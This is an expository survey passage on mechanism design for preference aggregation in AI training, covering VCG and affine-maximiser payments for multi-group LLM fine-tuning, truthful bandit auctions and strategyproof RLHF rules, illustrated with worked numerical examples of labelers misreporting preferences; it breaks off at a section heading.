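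The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism combines ideas that three economists published between 1961 and 1973. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) defines a person's charge as the loss their presence causes the others. This charge is the highest total value the others could have had without that person, minus the total value they get from the winning option.

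Suppose that the utilities of Ana, Ben and Chi are amounts of money, so that x is worth 0.5 to Ana in cash. If everyone is honest, x wins and the charges are:

| Person | Others' total for x | Others' total for y | Others' total for z | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Chi | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Ana pays because z would have won without her. She keeps 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15, which is more than the 0.1 she would get from z without paying. Ben and Chi pay nothing because x would still have been a best option for the others if either of them had been absent.

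If Chi claims (0, 0, 1), z wins with a total of 1.4. Without payments, this lie would raise Chi's utility from 0.3 to 0.65. But Ana and Ben together get 0.4 instead of the 0.8 they could have had, so Chi pays the difference of 0.4 and keeps only 0.25.

The general proof is short. Let u be a person's true utilities and s(a) the others' reported total for option a. If a wins, the person's utility after the charge is

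u(a) + s(a) − (the largest value of s).

Nothing the person reports can change s, so they want the machine to pick the option with the largest u(a) + s(a). An honest report makes the machine pick that option. For Chi, this sum is 1.1 for x and 1.05 for z, so the lie leaves Chi 0.05 worse off, which is also the group's loss. Under this formula, an honest person whose utilities are never negative can't end up below zero.

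Besides avoiding Gibbard's theorem, VCG removes the need to assume that each person's utilities add up to 1. If Chi claimed that z was worth a million, the charge would still be 0.4. If Chi really cared twice as much about every option, z would rightly win, and Chi would keep 0.9 after paying.

People may find it hard to put a price on each option, but the machine can estimate prices from their choices. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, ask each person K questions about which of two outcomes they prefer, fit a Bradley–Terry model to the answers, and use the fitted model to calculate VCG payments. With high probability, a person's gain from lying stays within a bound that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, so halving the bound takes about four times as many questions.

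In a simulation, an electricity company paid households to adjust their heating or cooling. After 1,000 questions, a household that overstated its cost parameters by 0.2 gained up to 0.22 if the company paid the costs it had inferred, but no more than 0.01 under VCG. The method assumes that the inconsistency in people's answers follows the Bradley–Terry model and that the company knows how inconsistent they are.

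### Fine-tuning one model for several groups

Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several attempts to add payments to RLHF, often by extending VCG. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider a provider that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its size, w, and a reward model that scores every possible answer. The trained model's value to a group is w times the average score of the model's answers. Training maximises the sum of these values, minus a penalty for moving the model away from its starting point.

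Without payments, this rule almost always rewards exaggeration. If a group gives every answer a positive score but doesn't score them all equally, it can gain by understating the score of its least favourite answer, whatever the other groups report. For groups whose lowest score is already zero, Sun and colleagues give a condition under which some lie benefits the group, and argue that this condition is very likely to hold.

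Even a tiny exaggeration can help the person who makes it, because training changes probabilities smoothly. Suppose the model initially gives three answers, x, y and z, equally often, and the scores are the utilities of Ana, Ben and Chi. Suppose also that the penalty is 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training then makes each answer's probability proportional to exp(total/0.1), so the model gives x 59 per cent of the time, y 5 per cent and z 36 per cent. If Chi reports 0.02 less for y and 0.02 more for z, the adding machine still picks x, but the trained model gives z 41 per cent of the time. Chi's expected utility rises from 0.414 to 0.434.

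To remove this incentive, Sun and colleagues use an affine-maximiser payment, which extends VCG to rules that maximise a weighted sum of people's values plus a fixed bonus or penalty for each outcome. To set a group's charge, the provider calculates the other groups' total value minus the training penalty for a model trained without the group, then subtracts the same quantity for the model trained with it. In the example, Chi's small lie gains the group 0.0206 but raises its charge by 0.0212.

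The provider has little freedom to charge anything other than the affine-maximiser payment. For common penalties, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, any other payment rule that keeps groups honest can differ from it only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If charges must also never be negative and no honest group may lose by taking part, the charge can never be lower than the affine-maximiser payment, and in some cases it must be almost identical.

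Training won't always use a group's scores exactly as reported. Sun and colleagues prove that if each score is off by at most ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model. With an error of 0.01, a group of five can gain at most 0.1 in total, or 0.02 per member.

A bigger practical problem is that each group's charge requires a model trained without that group, so with ten groups the provider must do eleven training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can compare the final model with versions saved during the main run. This needs no extra training, but it no longer guarantees honesty, because the saved versions depend on the report of the group being charged. Alternatively, the provider can train the comparison models only briefly. This preserves the guarantee, but some charges may become negative, in which case the provider would have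 to pay those groups.

### The Llama-2 experiments

Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Meta's open-weight language model Llama-2 7B, using two games with two simulated groups each. In one game, the first group wanted a harmless assistant and the second a funny one. In the other, the model summarised Reddit posts, and one group valued faithfulness and the other overall quality. The groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

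With the other group's report fixed, one group lied either by multiplying its reported size by α or by reporting β times its own reward model plus (1 − β) times the other group's. When β is above 1, the second lie penalizes whatever the other group likes. Both lies produced a model that the lying group valued more, but they also raised its charge, and honesty (α = 1 and β = 1) gave it the highest utility after payment in every game.

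Misreporting could have large effects. In a further test, groups of 4, 5 and 3 members valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour respectively. The first group tripled its reported size, which raised the model's value to that group from 1.05 to 4.00 but lowered the group's utility after payment from 0.43 to −2.51. The total value to all three groups fell from 6.94 to 4.00.

These experiments show that groups could gain from simple lies if there were no charges, but they are a weak test of the charges. Sun and colleagues blended models trained on single reward models into a fixed set of candidates, then picked the best candidate for each report instead of retraining the model. With a fixed set, the proof already guarantees that no group can gain by lying on its own, apart from errors in measuring the scores. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when real training misses the best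 model or when the provider uses one of the shortcuts. Sun and colleagues also tried only a few simple kinds of lie, each told by one group at a time, and didn't test groups that lie together, which VCG doesn't prevent.

### Charging while learning

Calculating a charge requires knowing what would have happened if someone had reported something else, and a machine that learns by trying options may have no way to find out. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008), in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, studied this problem in an auction for advertising space. Each of N advertisers states once, at the start, how much a click is worth to them. In each of T rounds, the machine shows one ad and records whether anyone clicks. It collects payments at the end.

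When each person's private information is a single number, as here, a rule can be truthful only if a higher bid never gets an advertiser fewer clicks. The right charge then depends on how many clicks the advertiser would have received at every lower bid. Suppose the machine shows Fay's ad in the first round because she bid more than Gus, and a click on it leads the machine to show her ad again. If she had bid less, Gus's ad would have appeared first, and a click on it might have led the machine to show his ad again instead. Nobody knows whether he would have got that click, so the machine can't calculate what Fay owes.

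Babaioff and colleagues require honest bidding to be best for each advertiser, whatever the others bid and whichever ads people would have clicked on. For two advertisers, they prove that a deterministic mechanism meeting this requirement must separate exploration from exploitation, which means it must ignore the bids when choosing an ad in any round whose result can affect later choices. They assume that an advertiser who values clicks at zero pays nothing and that the currency unit doesn't matter. For more than two advertisers, they also assume that changing one advertiser's bid can't move a round from one competitor to another.

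Separating learning from earning increases regret, because good bandit algorithms do both at the same time. Their regret grows roughly as √(NT), while the regret of a deterministic mechanism that separates the two grows at least as fast as N^(1/3)·T^(2/3). After a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. The gap is even wider when one ad is clearly better than the rest, because an ordinary algorithm's regret then grows only with the logarithm of T.

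A simple mechanism nearly achieves the T^(2/3) rate. It shows every ad equally often for a fixed number of rounds, then gives all the remaining rounds to the ad that has earned the most. Since bids don't affect the first phase, the mechanism can use the clicks from that phase to work out the lowest bid at which the winner would still have won.

Randomisation recovers most of the loss. *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) describes a mechanism that secretly replaces each bid, with a small probability μ, with a random lower one. It charges advertisers the full value they reported for their clicks, but anyone whose bid it lowered gets a refund, scaled up by 1/μ. The lowered bids show what would have happened if the advertiser had bid less, so the charges are, on average, exactly those that make honesty optimal. This holds for every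 pattern of clicks, as long as advertisers care about their average payment. With μ = 1/T and a suitable learning rule, regret grows only like √(NT log T).

Under this solution, with a million rounds and μ = 1/T, an honest advertiser almost always pays the full value of their clicks and makes no profit, but has a one-in-a-million chance of a refund that can be nearly a million times that value. Honest advertisers never lose money, but few businesses would want their whole profit to depend on such a small chance. Setting μ to 1/√T makes refunds a thousand times more likely and about a thousand times smaller, and for a fixed number of advertisers regret still grows at roughly the same rate. Wilkens and Sivan later showed that, in the worst case, no other method of this kind offers a better trade-off between variation in payments and lost performance.

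Sometimes people learn what an option is worth only by experiencing it. Kandasamy and colleagues study this case with a mechanism that chooses an outcome and charges people in each round. People then report how good the outcome was. The paper measures regret against VCG separately for the group, the individual participants and the seller. Over T rounds, at least one of the three regrets must grow like T^(2/3), even if everyone is honest.

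The running example suggests why. To charge Ana correctly, the machine needs an estimate of how much Ben and Chi value z, even though x is the best option. Each trial of z loses the group 0.05. After n trials, the error in Ana's charge is roughly proportional to 1/√n, and someone bears that error in every later round. The two losses balance when n is about T^(2/3). Kandasamy and colleagues give an algorithm that nearly matches this rate, but it is truthful only in the long run, meaning that a person may still gain by lying but the average gain per round approaches zero. Landolt and colleagues get the same T^(2/3) rate when people only compare outcomes.

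### Whose money counts?

VCG maximises the total amount people are willing to pay. This matches social welfare only if money is worth the same to everyone. Suppose Ben is so rich that a unit of money matters only a quarter as much to him as to Ana or Chi. He would then be willing to pay four times as much for each option, and the totals would become 2.0 for x, 2.05 for y and 1.95 for z. The machine would pick y, the worst option for the group, even though everyone reported honestly.

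The machine could correct for this by giving Ben's values a weight of 1/4, since affine-maximiser payments still make honest reporting optimal when people have different weights. But it would need to learn about his wealth from a source other than Ben, such as tax records, or he would have a new reason to lie.

Payments can make honest reporting optimal only for some decision rules. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) restates a result that Kevin Roberts proved in 1979. Suppose there are at least three options, people may value them in any way, and every option can win. Payments can then make a deterministic rule strategyproof only if it picks the option with the highest weighted sum of people's values plus a fixed bonus for that option. Roberts assumed that each unit of money is always worth the same to a given person. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) relaxes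 that assumption for a class of preferences and shows that, if nobody loses by taking part and nobody receives a subsidy, the rule must maximise a weighted sum of what people are willing to pay.

For some decisions, people may reject payments altogether. Charging a company's departments for influence over a shared model is much like splitting its cost, but charging citizens for influence over a public chatbot's values looks more like selling votes. Many people would probably object to that even if everyone were equally rich.

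*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) defends charging labelers, the people who rate a model's answers, for moving the combined result away from what the others want. Its example uses a rule based on the lowest probability anyone gives each answer. One labeler gives the first answer a probability of 0.6, and all the others give it 0.2. Honest reports produce a result of 1/3, but that one labeler can raise it to 0.6 by claiming 13/15, however many others there are. A government could impose the charge as a tax, or an AI company could deduct it from labelers' pay.

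Deductions seem the more practical of the two, since labelers usually expect to earn money. A company could pay a fixed fee and subtract the charges from it. Because the fee doesn't depend on labelers' answers, it wouldn't change their incentive to be honest, but it wouldn't reward effort either. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) also discusses methods that adjust the weight given to each worker's feedback instead of using money.

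### Where does the money go?

In the running example, the machine collects 0.35 from Ana. If nobody else can use that money, the group's total falls from 1.1 to 0.75. That is less than the 0.85 the group would get from y, the worst option, without any charges. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) describes such payments as "burned".

Sharing the money equally would bring back the incentive to lie. If Ben said that z was worth 0.34 to him instead of 0.3, option x would still win, but Ana's charge would rise to 0.39, which would increase Ben's share from 0.117 to 0.13. This is an instance of the Green–Laffont theorem. As *Learning Optimal Redistribution Mechanisms through Neural Networks* (2018) explains, no mechanism can in general be strategyproof, always choose the best option for the group and have payments that add up to exactly zero.

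A designer can still return part of the money if each person's rebate depends only on what the others reported. One safe method finds, for each of the N people, the smallest total that the machine could have collected given the others' reports, and gives that person 1/N of it. This returns nothing to Ana, Ben or Chi, because each of them could have given a report that led to no charges. *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022) uses machine learning to look for better rebates when a group decides whether to build something that everyone can use.

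*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (2026) balances the budget exactly by leaving people uncertain about which of several payment rules will apply, each with payments that add up to zero. Honesty is best for people who judge every report by the worst rule that might apply. This is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness, and someone who guesses the rule might do better by lying.

The money is less of a problem when an outsider can use it. For example, a provider that fine-tunes a model for several hospitals can put the charges toward its training costs. But VCG charges are zero when everyone agrees on the best option, so the provider can't rely on them to cover a fixed bill. They would also give the provider a financial interest in disagreement among its customers.

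### Helping the worst-off

Sun and colleagues point out that their payments don't work for training rules that maximise the worst-off group's utility or the product of the groups' utilities, because neither goal is a sum. The running example shows that no payments would work for the first goal.

Ana and Ben report honestly in this example, but there are two possible versions of Chi. The first, from the table, values x at 0.3 and y at 0.05, and the egalitarian machine picks x. The second values x at 0.9, y at 0.35 and z at 0, and the machine picks y because the worst-off person gets 0.35 from y and only 0.3 from x. Chi's charge can depend on which option wins but not otherwise on Chi's report, or Chi would always submit the cheapest report that led to that option.

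- The first Chi will honestly accept x only if x costs at most 0.25 more than y.
- The second Chi will honestly accept y only if x costs at least 0.55 more than y.

No prices meet both conditions. The second Chi prefers x to y more strongly than the first does but gets y, and payments can't make honest reporting optimal when outcomes are assigned that way.

Even coming close to the worst-off goal can be difficult. In one scheduling problem, each machine has a different owner, who knows how long every task would take on it. The aim is to minimise the load on the busiest machine. VCG gives each task to the machine that can do it fastest, so if one of ten machines is slightly faster at everything, it gets all the work. With ten equal tasks, the work then takes almost ten times as long as it would if each machine did one.

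*A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023) shows that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a better ratio than n for n machines. *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (2026) proves a limit of (n + 1)/2 for randomised mechanisms, which is 5.5 for ten machines. The problem is hard because each owner has several numbers to misreport. If machines differ only in overall speed, each owner reports a single number, and a truthful mechanism can find the best schedule, given enough computing time.

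## Can people who compare a model's answers be kept honest without payments?

People who compare a chatbot's answers usually work for a flat fee or for nothing, and charging them for their influence would often be impractical. Without payments, a developer can encourage honesty only through how the system combines their comparisons.

Kleine Buening and colleagues study this problem for k labelers, each of whom compares n pairs of answers chosen by the developer. They describe each answer by d features and assume that a labeler's reward is a weighted sum of those features. Each labeler's weights are private, and a strategic labeler answers as though their weights were different.

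Their simplest example has two labelers, whom we'll call Hugo and Iris, and two features, which we'll call detail and warmth. Hugo cares only about detail, so his weights are (1, 0). Iris cares only about warmth, so hers are (0, 1).

| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Detail and warmth | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0) |
| Hugo's reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Iris's reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
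| Total if Hugo reports (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A learner that estimates both people's weights and maximises the total picks a if they are honest. Hugo has nothing against warmth, but he can gain by comparing answers as though it annoyed him, because warmth is the only reason the learner picks a. The learner then picks b, which gives Hugo 0.75 instead of 0.5 and Iris nothing.

The same lie works against a learner that maximises the reward of the worse-off labeler. Suppose Iris's weights are (0.5, 0.5), so a is worth 0.5 to her and b is worth 0.375. With honest reports, the learner picks a. Hugo's lie makes it seem that a is worth nothing to him, so the learner switches to b.

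### How much damage can one labeler do?

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeler can destroy almost all the welfare that a welfare-maximising learner would otherwise deliver. Their example uses a third feature that nobody cares about. Suppose there are ten labelers, and none may report a weight vector longer than 1. Nine care only about the first feature, and each gives it a weight of 1/9. The tenth cares only about the second. Answer a has almost 1 of the first feature and nothing else. Answer b has 0.01 of the second feature and almost 1 of the third.

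Answer a is worth almost 1 to the group and answer b is worth 0.01. The tenth labeler gets nothing from a, so they claim to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1. If b has very slightly more of the third feature than a has of the first, the learner picks b. The tenth labeler gains 0.01, and the others lose all the value they would have got from a.

The lie works because the nine honest labelers have weak preferences, which together are only as strong as the strongest report one person may make. If everyone's weight vector had to have the same length, a would score about 9 and one labeler couldn't stop it from winning. Hugo's lie would still work under this rule, because b wins even after (1, −1) is shrunk to length 1.

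### The 1/k bound

Making the learner strategyproof can be just as costly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare. More data doesn't help, because the argument applies even if the learner knows everyone's reported weights exactly. It builds on Gibbard's theorem:

1. Give each answer a feature of its own, so that a labeler can value the answers in any way. Learning from comparisons is then a form of voting. A strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance must either obey one labeler or have at most two answers that can win.
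2. Suppose the rule obeys the first labeler, who values answer a at 1 and answer b at just under 1. Everyone else values b at 1 and a at 0. The rule picks a, which is worth 1 to the group, although b is worth almost k.
3. Suppose instead that only two answers can win. If everyone values two other answers highly and these two at almost nothing, welfare is close to zero.
4. A rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules that one person controls and rules in which only two answers can win. Give each labeler a long list of answers worth almost 1 to them, with just one answer appearing on every list. That answer is worth almost k to the group, and any other is worth about 1 at most. A rule controlled by one labeler uses only one list, so it can't identify the shared answer, and a rule limited to two answers will probably miss it too.

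In the paper's own version of the last step, the shared answer is everyone's second choice. This isn't quite enough, because a rule that draws one labeler and picks at random between their top two answers is strategyproof and would find the shared answer half the time. Using longer lists fixes this problem.

The bound also depends on how many answers there are. If nobody's reward is negative, picking an answer at random from three guarantees a third of the best welfare, far more than a thousandth, even with a thousand labelers. This guarantee is very weak for a language model, which can give an enormous number of different answers.

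### Why a median resists exaggeration

One way to avoid the bound is to assume that the options lie along a line and that people prefer those closer to their favourite. The economist Hervé Moulin analysed strategyproof rules for such "single-peaked" preferences in 1980. The standard example is choosing the median of people's favourites.

The household robot in the earlier example learns what fraction of the day to spend in the kitchen. Suppose Ben wants 0.2, Chi wants 0.3 and Ana wants 0.6.

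| Rule | Everyone is honest | Ana shows 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Every increase in Ana's report raises the average, so she gains by exaggerating. The median depends only on how many people are on each side of it. Ana is above it, so she can move it only by reporting less than 0.3, which would take it further from what she wants. Ben is below it and can only move it up, which would also take it further from what he wants. Chi already has her favourite. The designer can also add a few fixed, imaginary reports to pull the result up or down, and honesty remains best because nobody controls those reports.

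Medians of weights are harder to protect, because labelers care about the answers the weights lead to. In the running example, suppose the machine takes the median utility for each option and picks the highest. The medians are 0.3 for x, 0.4 for y and 0.3 for z. The machine picks y, the worst option for the group, and Chi gets 0.05. If Chi instead reports (1, 0, 0), the medians become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the machine picks x and Chi gets 0.3. Exaggerating the value of x lets Chi block y because the machine can pick only one option.

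Kleine Buening and colleagues rule out this kind of trade with what they call the hyperrectangle assumption. The average feature values the machine can produce must fill a box, so that it can set each feature without affecting the others. If the two features were detail and warmth, for example, its answers could be detailed and warm, detailed and cold, brief and warm, brief and cold, or anything in between.

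When the achievable feature values form a box, no feature limits another. The best policy for any set of weights then pushes each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative, so only the signs of the weights matter. With an odd number of labelers, the median weight is positive exactly when most of them report a positive weight, so taking the median amounts to a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, and because the features are independent, no labeler has a reason to give up one feature for another.

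This is a strong assumption. A box that contained both Hugo's and Iris's answers would also contain one with the detail of b and the warmth of a, so the two would have nothing to disagree about. Real answers involve trade-offs, since a more detailed answer is usually longer and a more cautious one is often less helpful.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

So far we have assumed that the machine has everyone's reported weights. In practice it has to estimate them from noisy comparisons, which introduces errors. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm that allows for these errors, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's answers most probable.

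1. For each labeler, find the MLE under the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that contains the labeler's reported weights with high probability. Its size shrinks roughly as √(d/n).
3. Choose one set of weights from each region and take the median of each feature's weight. Collect the medians from every possible choice.
4. Score each policy by its value under the least favourable of these medians, and pick the policy with the highest score.

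In the last step, the pessimistic one, the algorithm tends to keep a feature neutral if its median could plausibly be either positive or negative.

For labeler i, the gain from misreporting is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

c · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where c is a constant. Halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons. Some incentive to lie remains because estimation errors can hide the sign of a small weight. A labeler who slightly prefers warm answers can make sure the algorithm notices by pretending to prefer them strongly.

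The coverage factor, κᵢ, measures how poorly a labeler's comparisons test the features that a policy could produce. It is large if the labeler rarely saw two answers that differed in some important feature. Ordinary guarantees for this kind of learning require good coverage of only the best policy. This one requires good coverage of every policy, because a lie could steer the model towards any of them. Labelers can't change their own κᵢ, because the developer chooses the questions.

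If everyone is honest, the loss in average welfare is at most

c · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + c · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term is the price of using a median when welfare depends on the average. The second comes from estimating the weights. The same bound holds if labelers exaggerate in ways that are always at least as good for them as honesty, since these exaggerations keep the signs of their weights. The guarantees also extend to tasks with several steps.

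More labelers reduce the first term but increase the second. Ignoring the logarithms, halving both terms takes four times as many labelers and 64 times as many comparisons from each, or 256 times as many comparisons in total. The extra factor of k may come partly from the proof, which replaces the labelers' true weights with estimates one person at a time and adds up the errors. The factor remains in the bound even when all the labelers want the same thing.

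The first term has a more serious problem. The proof assumes that the labelers' weights are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails, and concludes that the median approaches the average as k grows. That is true of a bell-shaped distribution, but not of every distribution the proof allows. Suppose 30 per cent of people give warmth a weight of 0.9 and the other 70 per cent give it −0.1. The average is 0.2, but the median stays at −0.1 however many people take part. If warmth can range from −1 to 1, the median rule sets it to −1, which gives people −0.2 on average, while setting it to 1 would give them 0.2. Using the median limits the effect of one person's exaggeration, but it also discards information about how strongly honest people feel.

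### Voting on each question

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote on each feature with a vote on each question. It assumes that the machine receives everyone's weights directly, so they don't have to be estimated. The machine then repeatedly chooses between two answers, for a known mix of questions.

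For a question z, let α be the features of the first answer minus those of the second. A model with weights θ picks the first answer with probability σ(α·θ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the Bradley–Terry curve. The model's impact is the average, over all questions, of

α · (σ(α·θ) − 1/2).

A model's impact is a list with one number per feature, showing how much more of that feature people get than they would if the model chose by coin toss. A person's benefit from the model is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature. Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for any given person. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, called the impact space. Each point inside it corresponds to one model, if models whose weights differ but always lead to the same choices are counted as one.

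In a strategyproof mechanism, the other people's reports fix a menu of impacts for each person, and the mechanism delivers the one that person likes best. Lying can't improve the menu, so it can't get that person a better result. It is hard to find rules that do this for everyone at once.

Voting by issues is one family of rules that keeps people honest without payments. Each person's weights determine their vote on each question, and a rule turns the votes into a probability of giving the first answer. An extra vote for an answer must never make it less likely, and a unanimous vote must decide the answer. A person's total benefit is a sum over questions, and their vote on one question affects only that question, so they do best by voting honestly on all of them. Exaggerating doesn't help because only the direction of each preference counts. The box assumption is also unnecessary, because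 even when features are tied together, the machine's answer to one question doesn't restrict its answer to the next.

Random dictatorship belongs to this family. For each question, the machine picks one person at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and follows their vote. The expected benefits are the same if it instead picks one person at the start and uses that person's ideal model throughout.

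A developer needn't store a separate model for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can have the same impact as the whole lottery, as long as that impact lies strictly inside the space. The model's partly random answers then give every person the same expected benefit as the lottery. If the impact lies on the edge, as it does when everyone agrees on every question, a single model can come as close to it as the developer likes, but can't match it exactly. The match holds on average over the assumed mix of questions, so it can fail if people ask a different mix.

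### What random dictatorship costs

Random dictatorship, which follows the vote of one person chosen at random, ignores how much each person stands to gain. Suppose one person gains 10 if the model gives the first answer, and nine others gain 1 each if it gives the second. The first answer is better for the group, by 10 to 9. Random dictatorship selects it only one time in ten, for an expected total gain of 9.1, while a coin toss between the two answers would yield 9.5.

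Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case distortion of every random dictatorship is unbounded. Whatever odds it uses, some set of preferences makes the share of the possible benefit it achieves arbitrarily small. They measure benefits relative to tossing a coin, which makes extreme ratios easier to reach. In their worst case, large opposing interests cancel out, and even the best model does only slightly better than a coin toss.

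They also estimated the loss with real preferences. In each of four datasets, they fitted weights to every person's choices and compared an equal-odds random dictatorship with the best possible model:

| Choices about | Share of benefit lost | Average gap between majority and minority | Accuracy of fitted weights on new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should get a kidney | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
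| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

The chatbot data come from 2,387 people, and the food data from only 19. The loss is smaller where majorities are larger, because a randomly drawn person is more likely to side with the majority. In the kidney and food data, people mostly disagreed about how much each feature mattered, and rarely about whether it counted for or against an option.

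These figures depend on how well the weights describe people. By the standard measure that penalises confident mistakes, the fitted weights for the self-driving car predicted new choices worse than assigning each answer a 50 per cent chance. Some of the apparent disagreement, and so some of the 41.8 per cent loss, may therefore be noise. The calculations also assume that the recorded choices were honest, so they estimate the loss from using a strategyproof rule but do not show whether anyone would have lied under a different rule.

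In the running example, keeping people honest loses most of what the group could gain. If the machine chooses between two random options by following a random person, the group's expected total is 1.003. Tossing a coin gives 1.0 and always picking the better option gives 1.083, so the group gets about 3 per cent of the possible gain over a coin toss. A majority vote on each pair, which is another form of voting by issues, does little better, with the total of 1.008 given earlier.

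### Is ordinary RLHF strategyproof?

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it becomes strategyproof as the noise in people's answers disappears. Kleine Buening and colleagues found existing RLHF methods manipulable, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, concluded that labelers have an incentive to misreport. These results are compatible because the three papers make different assumptions about what the machine does with the labels.

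Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means the average probability that an answer beats another. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. If each answer can have its own reward r, the best fit satisfies

Borda count of y = average over answers z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

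The right-hand side increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda count gets a higher reward.

The strategyproofness result rests on a more general form of the same equation, which implies that the fitted model favours each feature exactly as much, on average, as the labelers did. Siththaranjan and colleagues then assume the developer looks for the answer with the highest reward, which turns the Borda count into a voting rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead assume the model chooses between two answers with the fitted probabilities, which amounts to following a labeler picked at random.

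Suppose, in the running example, that Ana, Ben and Chi compare every pair of options equally often and without noise. Ben likes x and z equally, so if he is honest he picks each half the time. He could instead always pick z.

| | Borda counts of x, y and z | Ben's utility if the machine always gives the top answer | Ben's utility if it chooses within random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is honest | 0.58, 0.50, 0.42 | 0.300 | 0.333 |
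| Ben always puts z above x | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

When the machine gives the top answer, Ben's lie creates a three-way tie, which gives his favourite, y, a chance of winning. When the machine chooses within pairs, the lie only changes how often x beats z, which Ben doesn't care about. Similarly, with machines that learn from demonstrations, Ana could gain by misleading one that picked the top option but not one that followed the fitted policy.

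Real RLHF is closer to the first case, because it trains the chatbot to earn a high reward. With the same starting point and penalty as in the earlier fine-tuning example, Ben's lie still gains him 0.024. Some developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the rewards. Halpern and colleagues explain that the fitted rewards then rank answers by how many majority contests they win. Ben's lie works there too, because it makes x beat y, y beat z and z beat x.

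### Noise, pooling and strength of preference

People can manipulate even a model that chooses with the fitted probabilities if labels are noisy. Suppose Hugo prefers the first of two answers by 2 and Iris prefers the second by 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Hugo picks the first answer 88 per cent of the time and Iris picks it 38 per cent of the time. A model trained equally on both people's labels gives the first answer 63 per cent of the time. If Iris always picks the second answer instead, this drops to 44 per cent. If Hugo responds by always picking the first, it rises to 50 per cent, and the labels no longer show that he cares four times as much as she does.

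Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that with such noise everyone gains by exaggerating, and that a bigger exaggeration is always slightly better. Iris is lying by Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition, because her answers no longer follow the probabilities given by her true rewards, though she might say she was just being careful. People who are already consistent gain little by exaggerating, because someone who picks their preferred answer 99 per cent of the time can raise their own share of the votes by only one percentage point.

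Consistent answers, however, give little information about how strongly people feel. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much welfare is lost when people with different preferences answer honestly. Halpern and colleagues report the results for rewards between 0 and 1, with η measuring how consistently people choose the answer they prefer. They report that when η is large, the distortion of pooled RLHF without a penalty can be at least about η, and any method that gets one comparison per labeler can have a distortion of about η/2. So as labels become less noisy, labelers gain less from exaggerating under pooled RLHF, but the worst-case loss when they are honest grows.

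Estimating each person's weights separately recovers more information about how strong each person's preferences are, but it also gives people more scope to exaggerate. A learner that adds up individual weights counts an inflated weight in full. With pooled labels, the most Iris can do is vote the same way every time, so her influence never exceeds her share of the data. But without a record of who gave which label, the learner can't take a median across people.

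| Method | Uses labels as | Machine's output | Can labelers gain by misreporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up individual weights | Separate estimates | Best policy for the total | Yes, possibly at great cost to the group |
| Pessimistic Median of MLEs | Separate estimates | Best policy for a cautious median | Only slightly, if features are independent and data plentiful |
| Pooled RLHF, read as a Borda count | One pool | Answer with the highest reward | Yes, even without noise |
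| Pooled RLHF with noisy labels | One pool | Choice with fitted probabilities | Yes, by being more decisive |
| Pooled RLHF in the noiseless limit | One pool | Choice with fitted probabilities | No |

### Who answers which questions

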